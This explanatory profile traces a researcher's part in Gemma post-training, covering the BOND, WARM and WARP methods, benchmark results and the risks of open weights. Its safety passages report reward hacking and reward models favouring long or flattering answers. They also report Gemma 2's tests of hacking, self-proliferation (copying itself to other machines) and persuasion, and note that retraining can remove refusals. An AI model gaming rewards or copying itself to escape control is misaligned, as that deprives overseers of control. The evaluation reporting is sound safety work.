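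If a model writes N + 1 answers to the same prompt and no two tie, each is equally likely to get the highest score from the reward model. The best of the first N therefore beats the remaining answer with probability N/(N + 1), which is 94% for N = 16.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND* (best-of-N distillation), worked out exactly how the selection changes the probability of each answer. Without ties, their formula becomes:

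π_best(y) = N · π₀(y) · p(y)^(N−1)

Here p(y) is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than y. With N = 16, the best answers become up to 16 times as likely as before, while an answer with p = 0.5 becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence from the original model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.84 nats for N = 16. That is a small change for such a high win rate, but each answer takes about 16 times as much compute to produce.

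BOND avoids generating N answers each time by using distillation to train one model to produce in a single attempt what the best of N would have been. This is partly imitation learning again, with the model's own best answers in place of a human expert's. BOND combines imitation with the opposite objective, which penalises the model for answers that best-of-N would rarely pick, because imitation alone tends to make the model spread probability across too many answers, while the opposite objective alone can make it repetitive.

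Training with a large N would still take a lot of computation, so the method works in small steps. Picking the better of two answers from a model that already produces the best of two is the same as picking the best of four, and ten such steps amount to the best of 1,024. In the practical version, the model in training writes one answer to each request, and a slowly moving anchor, like WARP's, writes two. The model learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers and receives a fixed penalty if its own answer scores below both.

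The penalty depends only on how answers rank, so an answer with a very high score gains no more than one that narrowly wins. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND harder to hack than ordinary RLHF. But it doesn't correct a wrong ranking, so if the reward model scores long answers too highly, BOND will still favor them.

In the main comparison, the team trained Gemma 7B with BOND and with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they ran at four strengths of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 1. BOND achieved a better balance of reward and KL than all four REINFORCE runs, and the team didn't have to choose in advance how far the model would end up from the original. But the comparison scored both methods on the reward they were trained to maximise, so it shows that BOND optimises efficiently, not that people prefer its answers. BOND appeared at the ICLR conference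 in 2025, and Google DeepMind also used it for released Gemma models.

### Hussenot's place in the author lists

Hussenot is ninth of 19 authors on the summarisation paper, third of seven on *WARM*, fifth of ten on *WARP* and third of 20 on *BOND*. Machine-learning papers usually list the main contributors first and senior researchers last, so Hussenot was probably not the main author of any of these four.

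Hussenot's ninth place is the least informative, because it falls in a group of eleven names in alphabetical order. The two third places are not alphabetical, and they suggest a substantial part in the work, but they don't show whether Hussenot contributed to the design, the experiments, the software or the supervision. A slide deck gives some evidence of where the idea for *WARM* came from. In it, Ramé appears as a student researcher supervised by Johan Ferret and a team called RL5X, and describes the project as applying findings from Ramé's own doctorate to reward models.

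## What does leading Gemma post-training involve?

Hussenot's personal page describes the job in only a few lines. The technical reports that the Gemma team publishes with its models show more of what the work involves. The team has to decide which example answers to train on, which larger model to learn from, what to reward, and how to tell whether the result is better.

Gemma began in 2024 with two models, of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The 2026 generation, Gemma 4, has five models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Google DeepMind offers each as a raw model, which only continues a text, and as a finished model that has gone through post-training. All five accept text and images, and three also accept sound.

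### The recipe from Gemma 1 to Gemma 4

In the first of Gemma 1's two post-training stages, the model learned from example requests and answers, some written by people and some by other models. Google DeepMind chose the mixture of examples by having a larger language model compare the answers of test models with those of a baseline.

RLHF came next. The team fitted the reward model to human raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

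P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the raters' choices. The team then used the scores to train the policy with a new, unnamed reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also used a large model as an extra judge to limit reward hacking.

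*Gemma 2* (2024) describes the first stage of post-training as behavioural cloning, the simplest method in Hussenot's thesis. The expert was now usually a larger language model, the teacher, which wrote most of the example answers. As in robotics, errors can build up once the small model strays from what the teacher wrote.

The team also used a form of distillation that addresses this. The small model writes its own answer, and at each word the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. The small model learns to match them, so it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Geist and Bachem, two of Hussenot's regular co-authors, helped write one of the two papers the team cites for this step.

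The reward model for Gemma 2 was about ten times as large as the policy and focused more on multi-turn conversations. The team also averaged models from training runs with different settings. It cites the WARP paper for this but doesn't use the name WARP in its description, and it doesn't mention WARM or BOND.

Only the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) names all three methods, BOND, WARM and WARP. It describes the team's reinforcement learning as "based on improved versions of" them, but doesn't explain the improvements. The team still used distillation from a large teacher.

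The team also no longer relied only on averaged reward models trained on human feedback. For programming, it ran the model's code and used the result as feedback, and for mathematics it rewarded answers that matched a known solution. A flattering tone doesn't affect these rewards, so they avoid some of the biases of reward models. But they work only where a computer can check the answer, and a faulty program can still pass incomplete tests.

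The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's. The three methods may still be in use, but the report neither names them nor cites their papers, and nothing else public confirms it. The main addition is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report explains how to switch this mode on, but not how the team trained the models to use it.

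The team has filtered its training examples in much the same way since Gemma 1. It removes duplicates and examples that contain certain personal information, toxic answers or a model misidentifying itself. It also includes examples that express uncertainty, attribute information to the supplied text or decline to answer. The team found that these made the models more factual without lowering other scores. They could also help offset a tendency of reward models to give hedged answers lower scores, which research on length penalties suggests.

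### What post-training changed

A new Gemma usually changes the architecture and training data as well as the post-training, so most comparisons between generations reflect all three changes. The Gemma 3 report allows a cleaner comparison because it includes scores for models of the same size before and after post-training. These scores are old and well below what current models achieve.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B, raw → finished | Gemma 3 27B, raw → finished |
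|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 75.2 → 76.2 | 78.6 → 76.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.1 → 55.6 | 50.0 → 89.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 51.2 → 51.8 | 48.8 → 87.8 |

Post-training barely changed knowledge scores in either generation, but its gain in mathematics grew from 13.5 points in Gemma 2 to 39 in Gemma 3. In programming, the gain grew from less than one point to 39, although the raw Gemma 3 model was slightly worse than its predecessor. The comparison is imperfect because developers usually give raw models a few worked examples, while the finished models had to solve the mathematics problems without any.

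The Gemma 3 scores also can't show how much WARM, WARP, BOND or any other part of the recipe contributed. The largest gains were in the two subjects where the team had rewards based on checkable results, which suggests that those rewards mattered. But the team changed its distillation at the same time, and published no experiment that removed one part of the recipe and kept the rest.

Human evaluators also found that Gemma 2 9B followed every instruction in 34.1% of requests, compared with 24.3% for the slightly smaller Gemma 1.1 7B. People who held long conversations with both models rated their satisfaction at 4.04 out of 5 for Gemma 2 and 3.32 for Gemma 1.1.

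For Gemma 3, the team relied on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. Its Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of d points implies an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). In March 2025, Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338, against 1220 for Gemma 2 27B, so it would be expected to win about 66% of comparisons between the two.

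Gemma 4 brought another large jump. The table also includes its smallest model, E2B. It has about 5 billion parameters, but the team counts only 2.3 billion as "effective" because the rest are in lookup tables.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 67.6 | 85.2 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 89.2 | 37.5 |
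| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1 | 80.0 | 44.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 84.3 | 43.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.0 | 76.0 | 38.0 |

Part of the difference comes from the extra computing that Gemma 4 uses on each answer in its thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacks. But even with that mode off, Gemma 4 31B scored 96.4 on RULER, a test of using information from very long texts, against 66.0 for Gemma 3 27B. Changes to the architecture may account for much of that gap, and the Gemma 4 report has no scores for the models before post-training, which would isolate its effect.

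On the Arena leaderboard of 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366, which implies that Gemma 4 would win about 62% of comparisons between the two. Kimi K2.5 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, had 1450, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. Arena measures what people prefer, so longer or more agreeable answers may do well there for the same reasons they do well with reward models.

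### Hussenot's part in each release

Hussenot is listed eleventh of 12 core contributors to Gemma 1 and sixth of 28 to Gemma 2, with no lead role in either. Dadashi was already one of the three technical leads for Gemma 2. Hussenot became one of four technical leads for Gemma 3, alongside Dadashi, Alek Andreev and Cassidy Hardin, with Armand Joulin as overall lead. The Gemma 4 report identifies no leads and lists more than 70 core contributors alphabetically, including Hussenot, Dadashi, Bachem, Ferret and Ramé.

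None of these lists gives anyone the title of post-training lead. That title comes from Hussenot's own page, and the best independent support for it is the technical lead role on Gemma 3. A large team produced the recipe and the scores, so they should not be credited to Hussenot personally.

Even less is public about Hussenot's contributions to Bard and Gemini, because Hussenot doesn't say which versions the work was for or what it involved. Their training recipes probably overlapped with Gemma's, since the first Gemma team trained its reward model in a similar way to Gemini's. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a medical version of Gemma, lists Hussenot as a contributor, but not as a lead or core contributor.

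### Intelligence per byte

Hussenot writes that the team pursues fast, private use on people's own devices through "the most intelligent-per-byte models". Bytes matter because a model has to fit in the device's memory. Gemma 4 12B has about 12 billion parameters, normally stored in two bytes each, so it takes up 24 GB, which is too much for many laptops. Quantization rounds the parameters so that most take about half a byte, which reduces the total to 7.65 GB. The team trains the models to account for this rounding so that they lose little quality.

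*Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents the model as one for laptops. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, shrinks to 0.8 GB for phones. Gemma 3 27B needs 14.1 GB even in its most compressed form, yet E2B beats it on four of the five tests in the table above. The Gemma 4 report doesn't give separate scores for the compressed versions, so the true gain per byte may be somewhat smaller.

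Post-training suits this aim well because it can improve a model without adding parameters. But thinking makes a model slower to respond on a small device. Outside Gemma, Dadashi also led the post-training of Gemini Nano v3, which runs on Google's Pixel 10 phone.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A local model is private because requests don't have to leave the device, but this also means Google can't see them or block dangerous ones. Once people have downloaded the weights, Google also can't ban a user or withdraw the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

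They can also retrain the model. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the first Gemma report that it "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent". This is a particular problem for post-training because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. Someone could also start from the raw model, which has had no post-training.

Gemma is now so widely distributed that recalling it is hardly imaginable. In *Inside the Gemmaverse*, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in August that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Developers had also published more than 100,000 variants in two years, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (IT之家, 2026). Retraining Gemma also has obvious benefits. Google DeepMind itself built CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, on Gemma 4, according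 to *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026).

For the first three generations, the team argued that a release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk, because larger and more powerful open models were already available. It also tested what its own models could do. The most detailed results are for Gemma 2 27B:

- **Hacking.** It solved 34 of 76 challenges in an easier set, compared with 12 for an earlier Gemma model for programming and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It solved one of 13 in a harder set and none of 13 in another.
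- **Self-proliferation.** This means copying itself to other machines and obtaining the resources to keep running. The model completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the ten full tasks.
- **Persuasion.** In a role-play between old friends, 80% of participants felt a personal connection with it. But it was much worse than human persuaders at convincing people of false answers to factual questions.

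The team also reported that the model knew little about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but gave no scores. In a comparison of answers to safety-related requests, raters favoured Gemma 2 9B over OpenAI's GPT-4o 57.8% of the time, counting ties as half, up from 42.8% for Gemma 1.1 7B. On RealToxicity, a public test where lower scores are better, Gemma 2 9B did slightly worse than Gemma 1.1 7B, scoring 8.25 against 8.04.

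The team published less for Gemma 3. It acknowledged that the "irreversible nature" of releasing weights called for rigorous assessment, but chose a streamlined set of tests, reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a weaker one. It found few violations of Google's safety policies and little knowledge of the same kinds of threats, but again gave no figures.

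That reasoning is sensible for raw ability, since a weaker model is unlikely to do what a stronger one can't. It is less convincing for an open model, because it doesn't show how easily someone could remove the safeguards or add specialist knowledge. The safety sections of the four reports don't describe any test on a model that the team had deliberately retrained for misuse.

For Gemma 4, the team reports major improvements in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. It tested the models without external filters, which is the right condition for weights that anyone can run, and found "minimal policy violations" at every size. But it gives no numbers for these safety claims and no results on hacking or weapons knowledge, even though the largest model scores twice as high as Gemma 3 on graduate-level science questions. The team says it followed Google DeepMind's Frontier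 Safety Framework, so it may have tested for such knowledge without publishing the results.

The Gemma 4 report doesn't repeat the claim of a negligible effect. The argument still holds to some extent, because several larger open-weight models ranked above Gemma 4 in June 2026. But those models need far more memory, and a capable model that fits on a laptop is easier to use and misuse.

Google has also loosened the legal conditions. Gemma 1's terms prohibited certain uses, which gave Google a legal basis for objecting to them, though it couldn't physically stop anyone. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that model's release under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

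### Hussenot's individual statements

There is no known talk, interview or post since the thesis in which Hussenot individually discusses post-training, alignment, risk or open models, though some may exist. Hussenot's personal page, the only individual statement found, doesn't mention safety or the risks of open weights. The arguments for releasing Gemma are the team's, and being named on the reports doesn't show how far Hussenot agrees with each of them.
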